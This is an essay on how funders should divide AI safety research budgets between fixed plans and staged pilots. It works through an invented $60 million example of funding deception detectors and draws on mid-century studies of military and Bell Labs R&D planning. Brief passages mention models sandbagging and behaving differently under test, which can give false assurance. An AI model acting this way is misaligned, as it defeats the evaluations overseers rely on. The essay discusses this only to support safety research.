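# Allocating Safety Research Funding When Research Outcomes Are Uncertain

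## The budget decision and a worked example

AI safety research is work on keeping AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes alignment (getting a system to act as its developers intend), methods for monitoring systems and stopping them when they misbehave, and security against theft and misuse. Nobody knows beforehand which approaches will succeed, so funders must decide how to divide a budget among them and how much to commit before early results come in.

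AI laboratories, governments and philanthropic funders all face this decision, but the resources they allocate differ somewhat. A laboratory allocates staff and compute (processor time for training and running models) at least as much as cash. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). By November 2026 it had also moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Governments mostly give money, although the UK's Alignment Project adds compute and mentoring to a fund of over £27 million, according to the Department for Science, Innovation &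 Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

The largest philanthropic funder by a wide margin is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion expected in 2026. The 2026 figure is more than half of the philanthropic money projected for that year from the funders listed in the *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest built largely on best guesses. A large part of the philanthropic split therefore depends on how one organisation divides its budget.

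Money, staff and compute are not freely interchangeable. A grantee with cash can usually buy compute fairly soon, but hiring a good research team takes months. Coefficient Giving argues that this makes money today worth more to an organisation than money in two years. This is a reason not to hold funds back. Compute grants can be even more restrictive than cash. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the lab's own service for training models further, and a researcher who turns out to need another engineer cannot use the credits to hire one.

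Funders are also short of staff time. A typical grant at Coefficient Giving now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the primary investigator, yet the organisation still names staff time as the main limit on its impact. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says the field as a whole has too few grantmakers. Every extra review of a half-finished project takes some of that time, so a plan with many reviews uses more of a funder's resources than its grant budget suggests.

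### Fixed plans and adaptive allocation

A *research line* is an approach that a funder can pay for, continue or stop separately from other approaches to the same problem. A *fixed plan* is an allocation that the funder settles at the start. In an *adaptive allocation*, later spending depends on results learned after the start.

A budget is adaptive if the amounts it allocates depend on research results, so they can't all be known in advance. A budget can change every year and still be fixed. Suppose a funder promises a research line 10 million dollars in the first year, 20 million in the second and 30 million in the third. Spending triples, but the plan is fixed because all three amounts are known on the first day and no experiment will alter them. Now suppose the funder promises the same 10 million for the first year and says that the remaining 50 million will go to this line if its first-year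 experiment succeeds, and to a different line if it fails. This allocation is adaptive, even though the funder wrote the rule on the first day, because the amount each line receives depends on the experiment.

In symbols, let $x_t$ be what a line receives in period $t$, and let $r_1, \dots, r_{t-1}$ be the results available before that period begins. Under a fixed plan $x_t$ depends on $t$ alone. Under an adaptive allocation

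$$x_t = f_t(r_1, \dots, r_{t-1}),$$

where at least one possible result would change the amount.

Three other terms describe parts of such a plan. A *pilot* is a cheap first stage of a research line, run to learn whether the rest is worth paying for. A *reserve* is money the funder deliberately leaves unassigned until results arrive. A contingency fund for cost overruns on a chosen line is not a reserve, because the funder cannot move it to a rival line in response to results. A *review point* is a date or result at which the funder decides whether to continue, expand, change or stop a line.

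Coefficient's Project Tailwind, a call for founders of new AI safety organisations, has something close to a pilot stage. It offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation at scale, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*. The smaller sum works as a pilot if getting the larger one depends on what the team does with it.

A programme can run a small stage first and still learn little from it before committing money to a large one. The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, which funds AI for science and not AI safety, has nine-month first-stage grants and three-year second-stage projects. UA.News' *US DOE announces $159M in AI grants for science* reports that the department issued the first-stage grants in July and, before the nine months were up, named twelve second-stage projects worth $159 million in total. Interim findings may have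 influenced the choice, but the final results of the first-stage grants could not have.

*Parallel funding* means paying for several research lines with the same aim at the same time. A foundation that supports one team on model security and another on alignment has a varied portfolio, but it is not funding in parallel, because the alignment team's success would not replace the missing result if the security team failed. Parallel funding can follow either kind of plan. A funder can carry three lines to completion whatever happens, or start all three and drop two after their pilots.

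### What the funder does not know

People who call research risky usually mean that it may not work. OpenAI gave a version of this worry as a reason for putting $7.5 million into outside alignment research in February 2026. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* quotes the company as wanting research that "would matter even if today's dominant methods turn out not to scale". If those methods do scale, some of that research may prove unnecessary, and a funder choosing today cannot tell whether they will. More money helps only up to a point, because research that rests on a false assumption about how future systems will behave can fail at any budget.

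A line of research can also produce results that look good but are wrong. Thinking Machines Lab describes an experiment where this could easily happen. Researchers would train a model further on defensive cybersecurity skills, then measure how much the training helps defenders and how much it helps attackers. If defenders gain more, the training may favour defence, it may only have suppressed offensive skills that a determined attacker could bring back, or the model may be sandbagging (performing below its ability while being measured). The initial measurement could look the same in all three cases, and telling them apart takes further work, such as deliberately attacking the model. Accepting that a safety method works when it does not is called *false assurance*, and it can be worse than having no method because people may rely on the one that doesn't work.

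Timing also matters, because even a sound and trustworthy result has little value if it arrives after developers have made the decision it was meant to inform. *Deadline risk* is the probability that a result arrives too late to be used because time was spent on learning first. Coefficient Giving reports that many experts now expect transformative AI (systems capable enough to reshape the economy and society) sooner than before, perhaps within a few years. One of its teams is planning specifically for that case, while its other AI teams hedge across a range of dates.

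Combining all this into one overall chance of success would hide the fact that reducing one uncertainty can increase another. A pilot reduces doubt about whether a line of research works, and repeating it under harsher conditions reduces doubt about whether to believe the pilot's result. Both take time, so both can increase the risk of missing the deadline. A funder who expects to need an answer within a year may reasonably accept weaker evidence than one who expects to have ten years.

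### The example

In this invented example, a funder has $60 million and wants a reliable way to detect when an AI system is deceiving its operators. Three research lines might produce one, with probabilities of 0.4 for line A, 0.3 for line B and 0.2 for line C. Each line needs a $5 million pilot and another $45 million to complete. A second working line would add nothing to the first.

A 0.4 probability that A works means that if someone completed a hundred lines of research that looked just like A at the outset, the funder would expect about 40 to succeed. Whether A is one of those 40 is already a fact about the approach. Funding A reveals that fact and lets people make use of it, but doesn't change it.

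The three probabilities are also *independent*: discovering that A fails says nothing about B or C. The chance that all three fail is then

$$0.6 \times 0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.336,$$

so about a third of the time there is no working line to find, however cleverly the funder divides the money. Real research lines often share assumptions, and in that case one failure is bad news for the others as well. Independence is a simplification, and a generous one.

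The costs are chosen so that the funder can afford to complete only one line. Completing a line costs 50, including its pilot, and the budget is 60. If the funder pays for one complete line first, it has 10 left, exactly enough for the other two pilots. If it first runs all three pilots for 15, it has 45 left, exactly enough to finish one line. Both plans pay for three pilots and one completion and cost 60 in total. They differ only in whether the funder picks the line to complete before or after seeing the pilot results.

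### What a pilot result does to the odds

The value of that difference depends on how informative a pilot is. Suppose line A's pilot comes out positive 80% of the time if the line works and 20% of the time if it fails. Each of these is a *conditional probability*, the chance of one thing given that another is true. We write the first as $P(+\mid W) = 0.8$, where $P(+\mid W)$ reads "the probability of a positive pilot, given that the line works".

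The funder needs $P(W\mid +)$, the probability that the line works given a positive pilot. Of a hundred lines like A, 40 work, and 32 of those have positive pilots. The other 60 fail, but 12 of them also have positive pilots. So 32 of the 44 lines with positive pilots work, and $P(W\mid +)$ is $32/44$, or about 0.73. This is lower than the 80% probability that a working line has a positive pilot.

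The other 56 pilots are negative. Eight come from lines that work and 48 from lines that don't, so the probability that A works after a negative pilot is $8/56$, or about 0.14.

This revision of a probability in the light of evidence is *Bayesian updating*, after the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes. As a formula, with $F$ for a failing line,

$$P(W\mid +) = \frac{P(+\mid W)\,P(W)}{P(+\mid W)\,P(W) + P(+\mid F)\,P(F)} = \frac{0.8 \times 0.4}{0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.6} \approx 0.73.$$

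The calculation is quicker with odds. Before the pilot, the odds that A works are 2 to 3. A positive result is four times as likely from a working line as from a failing one (0.8 against 0.2), so it multiplies the odds by four, to 8 to 3, which is again a probability of 0.73. A negative result divides the odds by four, to 1 to 6, a probability of 0.14. If working and failing lines produced positive pilots equally often, the multiplier would be one, and the 5 million would have bought no information about whether the line works.

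Pilots of the same accuracy for B and C would give the following.

| Line | Probability before the pilot | Chance of a positive pilot | Probability after a positive | Probability after a negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.06 |

The starting point matters a lot, since the same positive result makes A a fairly good bet but only brings C up to an even chance.

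A negative pilot result would drop A from the most promising of the three lines to below B and C, which are still untested, while a positive result would keep A first. The funder's estimates for A after the pilot, a 44% chance of 0.73 and a 56% chance of 0.14, average to 0.40, the same as before the pilot. Running the pilot does not make A more likely to work, and it benefits the funder only if some result would change how it spends the remaining money.

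In practice, the calculation is weakest in the 80% and 20% figures, which a funder also has to estimate. The 20% figure, for failing lines, is especially hard to know when a model may behave differently under test. Suppose failing lines like A actually pass their pilots half the time. A hundred lines like A would then produce 30 misleading positives alongside the 32 genuine ones, and a positive pilot would justify a probability of only about 0.52. A funder who still believed the 20% figure would put A at 0.73 and complete it, even if B stood at 0.63 after passing a pilot that really was as accurate as assumed.

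## The arguments for and against tight planning in industrial research

The example above assumes that $5 million can buy useful evidence about a line of research that costs $50 million. If real research didn't work like that, there would be little point in holding money back. Economists argued about this around 1960, when the US military was paying for missiles and supersonic aircraft unlike any in service, and companies such as Bell, General Electric and Kodak ran their own large laboratories. The argument was about tight planning, which means fixing a project's specifications, tasks and spending early and holding people to them. Tight planning goes further than a fixed plan, which settles only the money.

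### Klein's case against it

The case against tight planning came from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that did much of its work for the US Air Force. In *The Decision Making Problem in Development*, the RAND economist Klein (1962) compared building a bridge with developing a fighter plane. Bridge engineers work from information that already exists. They study the site, the traffic and the stresses before they start, and a well-designed bridge seldom needs much redesign during construction. Aircraft developers also start from careful drawings, but the drawings usually turn out to be wrong somewhere, and the developers spend a good part of the money producing the information that shows where.

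Klein drew on about fifty case studies, most of them military. Of six fairly recent fighters, four ended up with different engines from those their designers had planned on, three with different electronic systems, and three with a different operational role. Five needed extensive changes to the airframe. Only one had the parts and role its planners had intended, and even that one was going to matter less than they had hoped, partly because another fighter, begun for a different purpose, already did the job about as well. Of 24 weapon programmes, only three kept their first engine, and nine went through three or more.

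Developers still had a lot to find out even when the science was well understood. Most American airborne radars of the period used principles that engineers knew by the end of the Second World War. In ten of the dozen radar programmes Klein's group examined, the developers spent several times as much after the full-scale test as before it. Improving reliability probably took more of the money than everything else combined. Engineers ran a set until it broke, fixed the cause and ran it again under harder conditions.

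Surprises like these don't by themselves count against planning. Suppose two devices would do the same job and nobody knows what either will cost. If the uncertainty is as great near the end of the project as at the start, the developer can only pick the device with the lower expected cost and develop it.

Klein drew two curves showing how accurate a developer's estimates are at each stage of a project. On one, accuracy stays poor until the project is nearly over and then jumps. If development costs $100 million, the developer can improve the estimate only by spending the $100 million. The developer still has to decide whether to start, but after that a fixed plan does no harm, because no result arrives in time to change it.

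On the other curve, accuracy improves well before the end. In this case, spending $15 or $20 million might narrow the estimates a good deal, and the developer can take several candidates a short way before choosing one. Klein likened this to solving a crime by eliminating suspects quickly and cheaply.

He thought that projects close to the late-jump curve were rare. Jet engines were one of his examples. Testing a preliminary model for $5 to $15 million gave much better predictions than a design study did, although serious faults could still turn up after more than $150 million had been spent. Developers could usually tell which engines would be good by the time they had spent a third to a half of the total. On those figures, an early engine test cost at most about a tenth of the full programme, which is the same share as a pilot in the example.

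Klein also tried to measure the learning. One small study took 35 estimates of when a missile would be ready, made at different points in 8 missile programmes, and scored each as

$$\text{error} = \frac{\text{actual time to go} - \text{estimated time to go}}{\text{actual time to go}}.$$

An estimate of five years for a missile that will take ten scores 0.5, as does an estimate of one year for a missile that will take two. The score divides by the time left because later estimates would otherwise look better simply because they cover a shorter period. In seven of the eight programmes the errors shrank fairly continuously, and in five of those they shrank fast. In the eighth, the estimates made after work began were at first much worse than the original one.

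A larger study compared actual with estimated costs, using 71 observations from 22 aircraft and missile systems. Engineers graded each system by how big a technical advance it attempted. If developers learn as they go, errors in the estimates should be smaller at later stages and larger for more ambitious systems. Nine of twelve comparisons fit this prediction, though only some of the nine were even roughly statistically significant. None of the three contrary results was significant.

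In both studies, accuracy improved at a roughly constant rate over time. Klein argued that early spending must improve accuracy more per dollar than later spending, because developers have typically spent well under half the money by the halfway date. That seems likely, but he couldn't test it because he didn't have spending figures for all the programmes.

### What the evidence can bear

All of these figures come from military development, mostly in one country and one period. The RAND group chose cost cases for which it could get information, and Klein acknowledged that the fifty case studies were not a statistical sample. The cost study was also unfinished when Klein persuaded his colleague Robert Summers to "throw caution to the winds" and release preliminary results.

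A bigger problem is that the figures bear on whether estimates improve during a project, but don't compare flexible projects with tightly planned ones. Klein believed that nearly all the outstanding programmes had begun with a loose definition of the product, tested crude hardware early and tried several approaches to the hard problems, but this was his group's impression in hindsight. He also claimed that an engine team held to an exact combination of thrust and fuel economy would eventually succeed, but could have built an engine that was better on both with the same effort. He admitted that he couldn't offer evidence that would convince a sceptic.

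In a comment published with the chapter, Frederic Scherer, of a Harvard project on weapons buying, accepted that developers learn but pointed out that they learn different things at different rates. The table gives his ordering, with rough equivalents for a deception detector in the last column.

| What the developer doesn't know | When the doubt falls | Rough equivalent for a deception detector |
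|---|---|---|
| Whether it is feasible, and how well it performs | Sharply, early on | Can it catch deception that researchers have planted? |
| Development time and cost, production cost | At a steady rate | How much more work will it take? |
| Reliability, operating cost, military usefulness | Mostly late | Does it still work on new models, at a price developers will pay? |

The most useful point in the exchange for anyone planning a pilot is that early tests are much better at showing that something can work at all than at showing that people can rely on it. A safety funder who mistakes evidence that something can work for evidence that it is reliable will be falsely assured.

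Scherer also objected that people had caused most of the trouble Klein blamed on technology. He guessed that less than 30% of the overruns in time and cost came from technical difficulties that were unforeseeable and unavoidable. He attributed the rest to estimates made low to sell a programme, officials who changed their minds, funding gaps, slow decisions and contractors who put their best engineers on something else. One fighter, probably among Klein's six, went through four engines, and its planners had known from the start that they might use any of them. The first went to an aircraft with higher priority. The second fell a year behind, and its maker didn't want to build so few. The third was a stopgap, and the fourth went into service.

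Klein replied that it's easy to see in hindsight what someone could have known. A buyer could scale up the estimates if they were all optimistic to a similar degree, but nobody could tell beforehand whether a system would cost 50% more than its estimate or three times as much. He also noted that the fighter whose backers had pushed hardest for it needed the most extensive changes before it was fit for use.

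Neither man had the data to settle the 30% figure. Even if Scherer was right about his causes' share, they don't all favour tight planning. Slow decisions and changes of mind call for discipline, but estimates made low to win approval are a reason not to fix a plan and commit the whole budget on the proposer's word.

Scherer and Klein were also partly talking about different work. Scherer mostly meant assembling known pieces into a system, while Klein included inventing a new compressor. Both agreed that at some point the main technical doubts are gone and somebody has to settle the details. Klein wanted freedom before that point, and Scherer wanted firmness after it. This leaves open how a manager can tell when that point has come.

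### How Bell timed its commitments

Bell Telephone Laboratories faced that question in the 1950s with TH, a chain of radio towers about thirty miles apart that carried telephone calls and television over long distances. *Strategy and Organization in a System Development Project* (Marschak, 1962) reconstructs TH's history from project documents and a few interviews.

Bell spent 1949 to 1951 on the parts of the project it understood least, mainly an amplifier for a higher radio frequency than its existing system used. Engineers compared a new device, the travelling-wave tube, with a modified version of an old one and favoured the new device. They also studied how to pack neighbouring channels together without interference. In 1952 management authorised preliminary planning at a low level, with a cap on staff. The proposal it approved gave no estimate of the total development effort. A second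 proposal in 1954 included that estimate, a schedule and much more specific predictions, and management authorised completion. By the end of that year the project had used about 78 of an estimated 345 person-years of technical work.

Before 1954, the team deliberately left some questions open in its planning. It considered putting a low-noise tube in every receiver, but dropped the idea early in 1954 because the experimental tubes were disappointing and another component had turned out better than expected. It rejected one of two designs for the relay stations in the same period. If the whole TH system had looked bad, Bell could have built more of the older system for a while.

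The finished system came close to its performance goals, and no component ran much more than six months late. But the 1954 plan badly underestimated the staff needed for 1955 to 1957. It predicted 183 person-years, and Bell used about 250, some 37% more. Most of the extra staff time went to handling surprises that would otherwise have delayed the system or made it worse.

Bell could find the extra people, but the funder in the worked example can't, because its plan already uses the whole budget. A 37% overrun on the $45 million completion stage would add more than $16 million. Running pilots first helps the funder choose a line, but it doesn't provide money for that line's overruns.

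TH is one project at an exceptionally good laboratory, and the RAND researchers had started with highly successful firms partly because those firms were more willing to talk. Marschak claimed only that TH's history was consistent with his conjecture that early, massive commitments produce more failures for the same money. He had seen such failures in military projects but published no matched case.

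### The reasons for planning

One argument for tight planning is that parts have to fit together. Scherer gave the example of a 12-cubic-foot navigation system that has to go into 9 cubic feet of aircraft. His point is hard to dispute where components depend on one another, but a planner can address it by fixing the boundaries between parts and leaving the design of each part open. At Bell, the planners set a limit on the noise in the whole system and gave each part a share. If one part exceeded its share, another could make up the difference.

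How firmly they specified a component depended on how uncertain it was and how much else relied on it. They set precise figures in 1954 for an isolator, a device that blocks stray reflections, because by then they knew it worked and little else depended on its exact properties. The power supply was a routine job, yet they kept its requirements broad until 1955 because it had to suit many components that were still changing. The case for coordinating lines A, B and C in the example this way is much weaker, because they are rivals and nothing in B has to fit inside A.

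A second reason is that some work takes a long time however much anyone spends. Bell had no test equipment for TH's frequency range. Some items needed up to a year and a half, and extra staff within the limits Bell had set wouldn't have shortened that. Bell started on the main items in 1950 and 1951, before it had authorised the system. This supports committing early only to items like these, which were straightforward to build and which the project would need however the open questions turned out. Starting early on a particular amplifier design would have meant gambling on the answer to one of those questions.

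The argument from accountability is harder to answer. A funder who gives millions of dollars is entitled to know what the money is for, and a detailed plan provides something to check. Many industrial laboratories nevertheless did without one. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Invention*, a survey also written at RAND, cites a Harvard Business School questionnaire in which more than half the laboratories received their whole budget as a lump sum. Directors of well-known laboratories said that management didn't dictate their projects, though some expected tighter control if good results stopped. They had earned this freedom over years of good results, a record that a new grantee doesn't have.

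Bell's two proposals suggest a way to hold a new team accountable without claiming to know how the research will turn out. The team answers for one stage at a time and uses what it learned to justify the next request. Holding people to a detailed plan can leave the funder knowing less. In the troubled projects Marschak had seen, a central authority assigned tasks to isolated groups, and a group that suspected its task was much harder than planned tended to keep quiet until the situation was serious. The TH managers, by contrast, encouraged teams to say early when a small change in requirements would make their work easier.

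The remaining worry about loose planning is that projects will drift, and the record of laboratories that gave researchers freedom supports it. Nelson reports that research directors seldom decided to stop a project, and that most projects either succeeded or petered out. Formal selection also rejected few proposals. In one survey, nine in ten laboratories accepted more than three quarters of the written proposals they received, mostly because people had already agreed on the work informally.

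This is a problem for Klein's detective analogy, which depends on ruling out options, because the people in charge of these laboratories rarely ruled any out. If every pilot leads to full funding, the allocation isn't adaptive, however many reviews it includes. A fixed plan ends on a known date, but until then it keeps funding a line of research even if its pilot has failed. Scheduled reviews with consequences for funding deal more directly with projects that drift on.

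Technical alternatives take staff time to evaluate, though. Scherer had seen project managers break down because ideas arrived faster than anyone could evaluate them. A funder already short of grantmakers could easily have the same problem.

### Freedom of method and freedom of aim

Scientists in the industrial laboratories usually had more freedom to choose how to work on a problem than which problems to work on, though the laboratories have a reputation for letting them do as they liked.

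C. E. K. Mees, who ran research at Kodak, argued for freedom by ranking who should choose research. He put the researcher first and the head of department second, followed by steadily worse choosers down to a committee of company vice-presidents, which he said was wrong every time. Nelson, who quotes him, reports that Mees's laboratory had departments for fields such as colour photography and the chemistry of high polymers, and that about three quarters of Kodak's research and development took place in the laboratories of its manufacturing divisions. Kodak's researchers made their choices inside an organisation that had already decided it was interested in photography. Mees's ranking makes sense as a claim about knowledge, because the person nearest an experiment usually knows best what it could show, but that person may not know best what the company needs.

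General Electric gave its researchers even more freedom. When Henry Ehrenreich arrived there in 1956 with a new doctorate, he asked his supervisor for suitable topics. The supervisor told him that the choice was entirely his, and that at the end of the year he would call people at Bell to ask how Ehrenreich was doing. *The decline of unfettered research* (Odlyzko, 1995) retells this story but adds that Ehrenreich worked on semiconductors, a new field in which almost anything he found might be worth money to General Electric. He would have quickly discovered the limits of his freedom if he had switched to genetics.

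Bell Labs gave its researchers freedom within limits. *How did places like Bell Labs know how to ask the right questions?*, an essay that draws on Jon Gertner's history of the laboratories, describes this policy as a long leash and a narrow fence. When John Pierce joined in 1936, his managers told him to do research on vacuum tubes and gave him little other direction. He found this bewildering and later said that "too much freedom is horrible". He worked out what to do by talking to colleagues who needed better tubes. Researchers couldn't refuse a request for help. Keeping research tied to the company's needs also took many skilled people. About a tenth of the whole staff were systems engineers, who matched the telephone network's problems with what the scientists were finding, and at times there were about as many of them as there were basic researchers.

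These accounts rely on the memories of successful insiders, so they can't show that the policy caused the success. They do suggest that a funder can sensibly set the aim, such as a reliable deception detector, and leave the method to the researchers. Reviewers can then judge the work against that aim, and a team can change its method without breaking its promise.

A fixed aim will shut out some good work. Whitfield Diffie, Martin Hellman and Ralph Merkle were working on a government grant for information theory when they invented public-key cryptography, which now protects much of the internet's traffic. The grant had no agreed deliverables, and the proposal hadn't mentioned the idea. Odlyzko admits in *The future of research* that the example is weaker than it looks, because hardly anyone used the invention for about 15 years and someone else would probably have found it by the time it mattered.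 He still thinks having it early saved a lot of effort on clumsier systems.

The same essay also describes a case where free choice of topics left a gap. Academic cryptographers, who were free to choose their topics, had made steady progress on a few well-defined problems such as factoring large numbers. In 1995 Paul Kocher, a security consultant with a recent biology degree, found that an attacker could break some systems just by measuring how long they took to decrypt a message. He had looked at the whole system while the experts were working on its best-known part. Letting researchers choose their topics doesn't guarantee that someone will cover every gap, and AI safety has many gaps between specialties where problems could be missed in the same way.

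### Why companies tightened control

By the 1990s the freedom Ehrenreich had enjoyed was almost gone from industry, although total spending on research and development was still rising. Odlyzko, then a mathematician at Bell, didn't accept the usual explanation that managers were short-sighted. He argued that companies had followed different policies for decades, and if free research had been the most profitable, the firms that kept it should have outperformed the rest.

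He thought the growth of research itself was responsible. Xerox began selling copiers in 1950, 13 years after the invention of the process, and kept most of the profits for more than two decades. When IBM researchers announced a new kind of superconductor in 1987, other laboratories made important advances within weeks. A company that pays for a discovery now has to share it much sooner.

Steady progress elsewhere also lowers the value of a modest improvement. *We still need unfettered research* (Odlyzko, 1995) gives the example of a 25% gain in a field where performance doubles every 18 months. Waiting about six months ($18 \times \log_2 1.25 \approx 5.8$) brings the same gain.

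These two arguments do not carry equal weight for a safety funder. Losing profits to a rival is a problem for a company but hardly for a philanthropist, who should be pleased if three other laboratories adopt a working deception detector within weeks. The argument about waiting applies to everyone. If next year's models will make a safety project easy, paying a team to do it the hard way now makes sense only if someone needs the answer sooner.

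Odlyzko didn't want free research to disappear. Experts who follow their own interests often see changes coming before business planners do, and he recalled networking researchers who tried and failed to interest their managers in the internet. He also defended what he called "creative inefficiency", meaning room for researchers to leave the planned path or pursue an unapproved project on the side. In a panel discussion printed in the National Research Council's *Assessing the Value of Research in the Chemical Sciences* (1998), James Mitchell of Bell said that about 5% of researchers there were still free to follow any hunch.

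### Stage-gate management

Many companies replaced the old freedom with formal reviews. In stage-gate management, managers divide a project into stages separated by review points called gates. At each gate they compare the project with criteria they wrote in advance, then continue it, send it back for more work, put it on hold or stop it.

There is little direct evidence of how stage-gates affect research. The most specific example comes from the same National Research Council panel, where Francis Via of the chemical company Akzo-Nobel relayed a report about 3M, a manufacturer known for managing innovation well. 3M had introduced metrics, controls and stage-gates into its earliest exploratory research to improve it. Over three years, it concluded that they did not belong there because work at that stage needs flexibility and tolerance of uncertain outcomes.

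This is weak evidence, because Via was relaying a talk he had heard about, 3M had changed several things at once, and nobody mentioned a comparison group. Still, it fits Nelson's finding forty years earlier that laboratories took schedules seriously for projects with little uncertainty but almost never for broad research. Nelson also found wide agreement that calculations of cost and payoff meant next to nothing for research with no specific practical goal.

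Bell's authorisations of TH in 1952 and 1954 worked much like gates, and they seem to have done no harm, probably because management each time asked a question the engineers could answer by then. In 1952 it asked whether the early work justified two more years at low cost. It didn't demand a full schedule and staffing plan until 1954. If a gate requires an estimate of an exploratory project's final payoff, researchers will invent a number, and managers will then either reject good work or learn to approve everything.

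### Deciding which parts to plan tightly

A funder can take each part of a programme in turn and ask what would happen if that decision stayed open until the next results came in. Let $p$ be the probability that those results would change the decision, $R$ the cost of undoing it and redoing whatever depends on it, and $D$ the cost of waiting, in idle staff and lost months. It makes sense to fix the part now if

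$$pR < D.$$

This is a rough version of the balance Marschak describes for TH's components, between having to revise the whole system and delaying it. None of the three quantities is easy to estimate, but it's often obvious which side is larger.

In the $60 million example, all three pilots need AI models that are known to deceive, so that detectors can be tested on them. Suppose these models take six months to build and the pilots' budgets already cover them. Every line will need them, so $p$ is close to zero, and each month they are late delays all three lines. The funder should specify and order them on the first day.

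The pass mark for each pilot should also be fixed in advance, because the 80% and 20% figures apply only to a pilot with one particular pass mark. If the funder or the team moves it after seeing the results, the 0.73 calculated from those figures for line A is no longer valid.

The choice of which line gets the last $45 million should stay open. Before the pilots A is the favourite. It loses that place if its own pilot is negative and at least one of the others is positive, which has a probability of

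$$0.56 \times (1 - 0.62 \times 0.68) \approx 0.32.$$

So the results would change where the programme's largest payment goes about a third of the time, and only a very costly delay could justify deciding it before they arrive. How each team runs its pilot can also stay open. No other team is building on those details, so $R$ is small, and the team will probably learn something every week that makes it want to change them.

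Parts are hard to plan when they are very uncertain and everything else depends on them, because $p$, $R$ and $D$ are then all large. Bell started on one such part, TH's travelling-wave amplifier, before almost anything else. It stated the amplifier's requirements loosely for years and settled the easy features, such as its power needs, first. For much of 1956, Bell's engineers worked on two rival magnet designs in parallel. The amplifier still caused some of the project's worst delays, and Marschak couldn't say whether more exploration at the start would have prevented them. A funder of such a part should start it early, specify its requirements as ranges instead of single figures, and keep some contingency money for it.

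## How much to commit now and how much to hold back

In the $60 million example, there is about a one-in-three chance that pilot results would change which research line gets the last $45 million. The funder has to weigh this reason to wait for the results against the drawbacks of waiting.

### The staging calculation

The best fixed plan completes line A, the favourite, for $50 million, and produces a working detector with probability 0.40. The staged plan spends $15 million on three pilots and holds $45 million for whichever line looks best afterwards. If pilots were never wrong, the staged plan would succeed whenever at least one line works, which has a probability of

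$$1 - 0.6 \times 0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.664.$$

With the example's error rates, 80% of working lines and 20% of failing lines pass their pilots. After the pilots, the funder completes the line most likely to work, which leaves four cases.

| Pilot results | Line to complete | Chance of these results | Chance the line works | Contribution to success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A positive | A | 0.440 | 0.73 | 0.320 |
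| A negative, B positive | B | 0.213 | 0.63 | 0.134 |
| A and B negative, C positive | C | 0.111 | 0.50 | 0.056 |
| All negative | A | 0.236 | 0.14 | 0.034 |

The contributions add up to about 0.544, which is 0.144 more than the fixed plan. This gain is the reserve's *option value*, the value of being able to decide after learning something rather than before. With perfect pilots, the option value would be 0.264.

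Piloting B and C costs the funder an extra $10 million, since A's pilot is part of completing A under either plan. If a working detector is worth $V$ million dollars, the gain exceeds this cost when $0.144V > 10$, or when the detector is worth more than about $70 million. Completing A outright is worthwhile only if $0.4V > 50$, or when the detector is worth more than $125 million. So anyone who would pay for A outright should also be willing to pay for the two extra pilots, as long as the delay has no downside.

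If the pilots were uninformative, the funder would complete A regardless of their results. The probability of success would again be 0.40, and the $10 million would be wasted.

### Adding deadline risk

Let $d$ be the deadline risk, counting only detectors that the fixed plan would have delivered in time. If the fixed plan might also miss the deadline, that risk reduces both plans' chances in the same proportion and drops out of the comparison. With $S$ for the staged plan's probability of success, staging wins if

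$$(1-d)\,S > 0.40, \quad\text{or}\quad d < 1 - \frac{0.40}{S}.$$

The table gives the break-even value of $d$ for pilots of different quality. A pilot with 70% accuracy passes 70% of working lines and rejects 70% of failing ones.

| Pilot accuracy | Staged success if never late | Break-even deadline risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 0.40 | 0% |
| 60% | 0.42 | 5% |
| 70% | 0.48 | 17% |
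| 80% | 0.54 | 26% |
| 90% | 0.61 | 34% |
| 100% | 0.66 | 40% |

A slightly informative pilot can be worth nothing. If the pilots are less than about 55.5% accurate, A remains the favourite even when its own pilot is negative and B's is positive, so no result could change the choice.

Staged funding can become much less effective when failing lines pass by mistake. If working lines still pass 80% of the time but failing lines pass half the time, staged success drops to 0.45 and the break-even deadline risk drops to 11%.

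Waiting is also less valuable when one line is a strong favourite. If A started at 0.70 instead of 0.40, pilots with the original error rates would raise the chance of success only to about 0.75, and a 6% deadline risk would cancel the gain. Holding money back is most valuable when the leading lines have similar odds and a pilot could easily reverse their order.

To estimate $d$, a funder needs to know how long the pilots hold up the main work and how likely the deadline is to pass in that time. Suppose that in any month there is a 3% chance that developers make the decision the detector was meant to inform. A delay of $m$ months then gives

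$$d = 1 - 0.97^m.$$

A six-month delay carries a deadline risk of about 17%, which still leaves the staged plan ahead at 0.45. The staged plan falls behind if the delay exceeds about ten months with 80% accurate pilots, or about seventeen months with perfect ones. The 3% monthly risk used here is invented, and a real funder would have to estimate it from very uncertain forecasts of AI progress.

The length of the delay is easier to work out, and it may be shorter than the pilot. If A's team would have run its six-month pilot before the main stage anyway, and all three pilots run at once, the staged plan delays the work only while the funder reads the results and decides. A slow committee could then cause most of the deadline risk. If A's team could have started the main stage on the first day, the delay includes the full six months of the pilot.

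Starting A's main stage while the pilots are still running would save time, but in this example it would leave the funder unable to finish B or C. Finishing either one takes $45 million after the pilot, so spending even $1 million of the reserve on A rules out both. When research comes in large indivisible stages, there is often no useful option between committing and holding back.

### Other costs of a reserve

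A reserve has drawbacks besides delay. The figures for them are invented, like the rest of the example, but they give an idea of how much each one matters.

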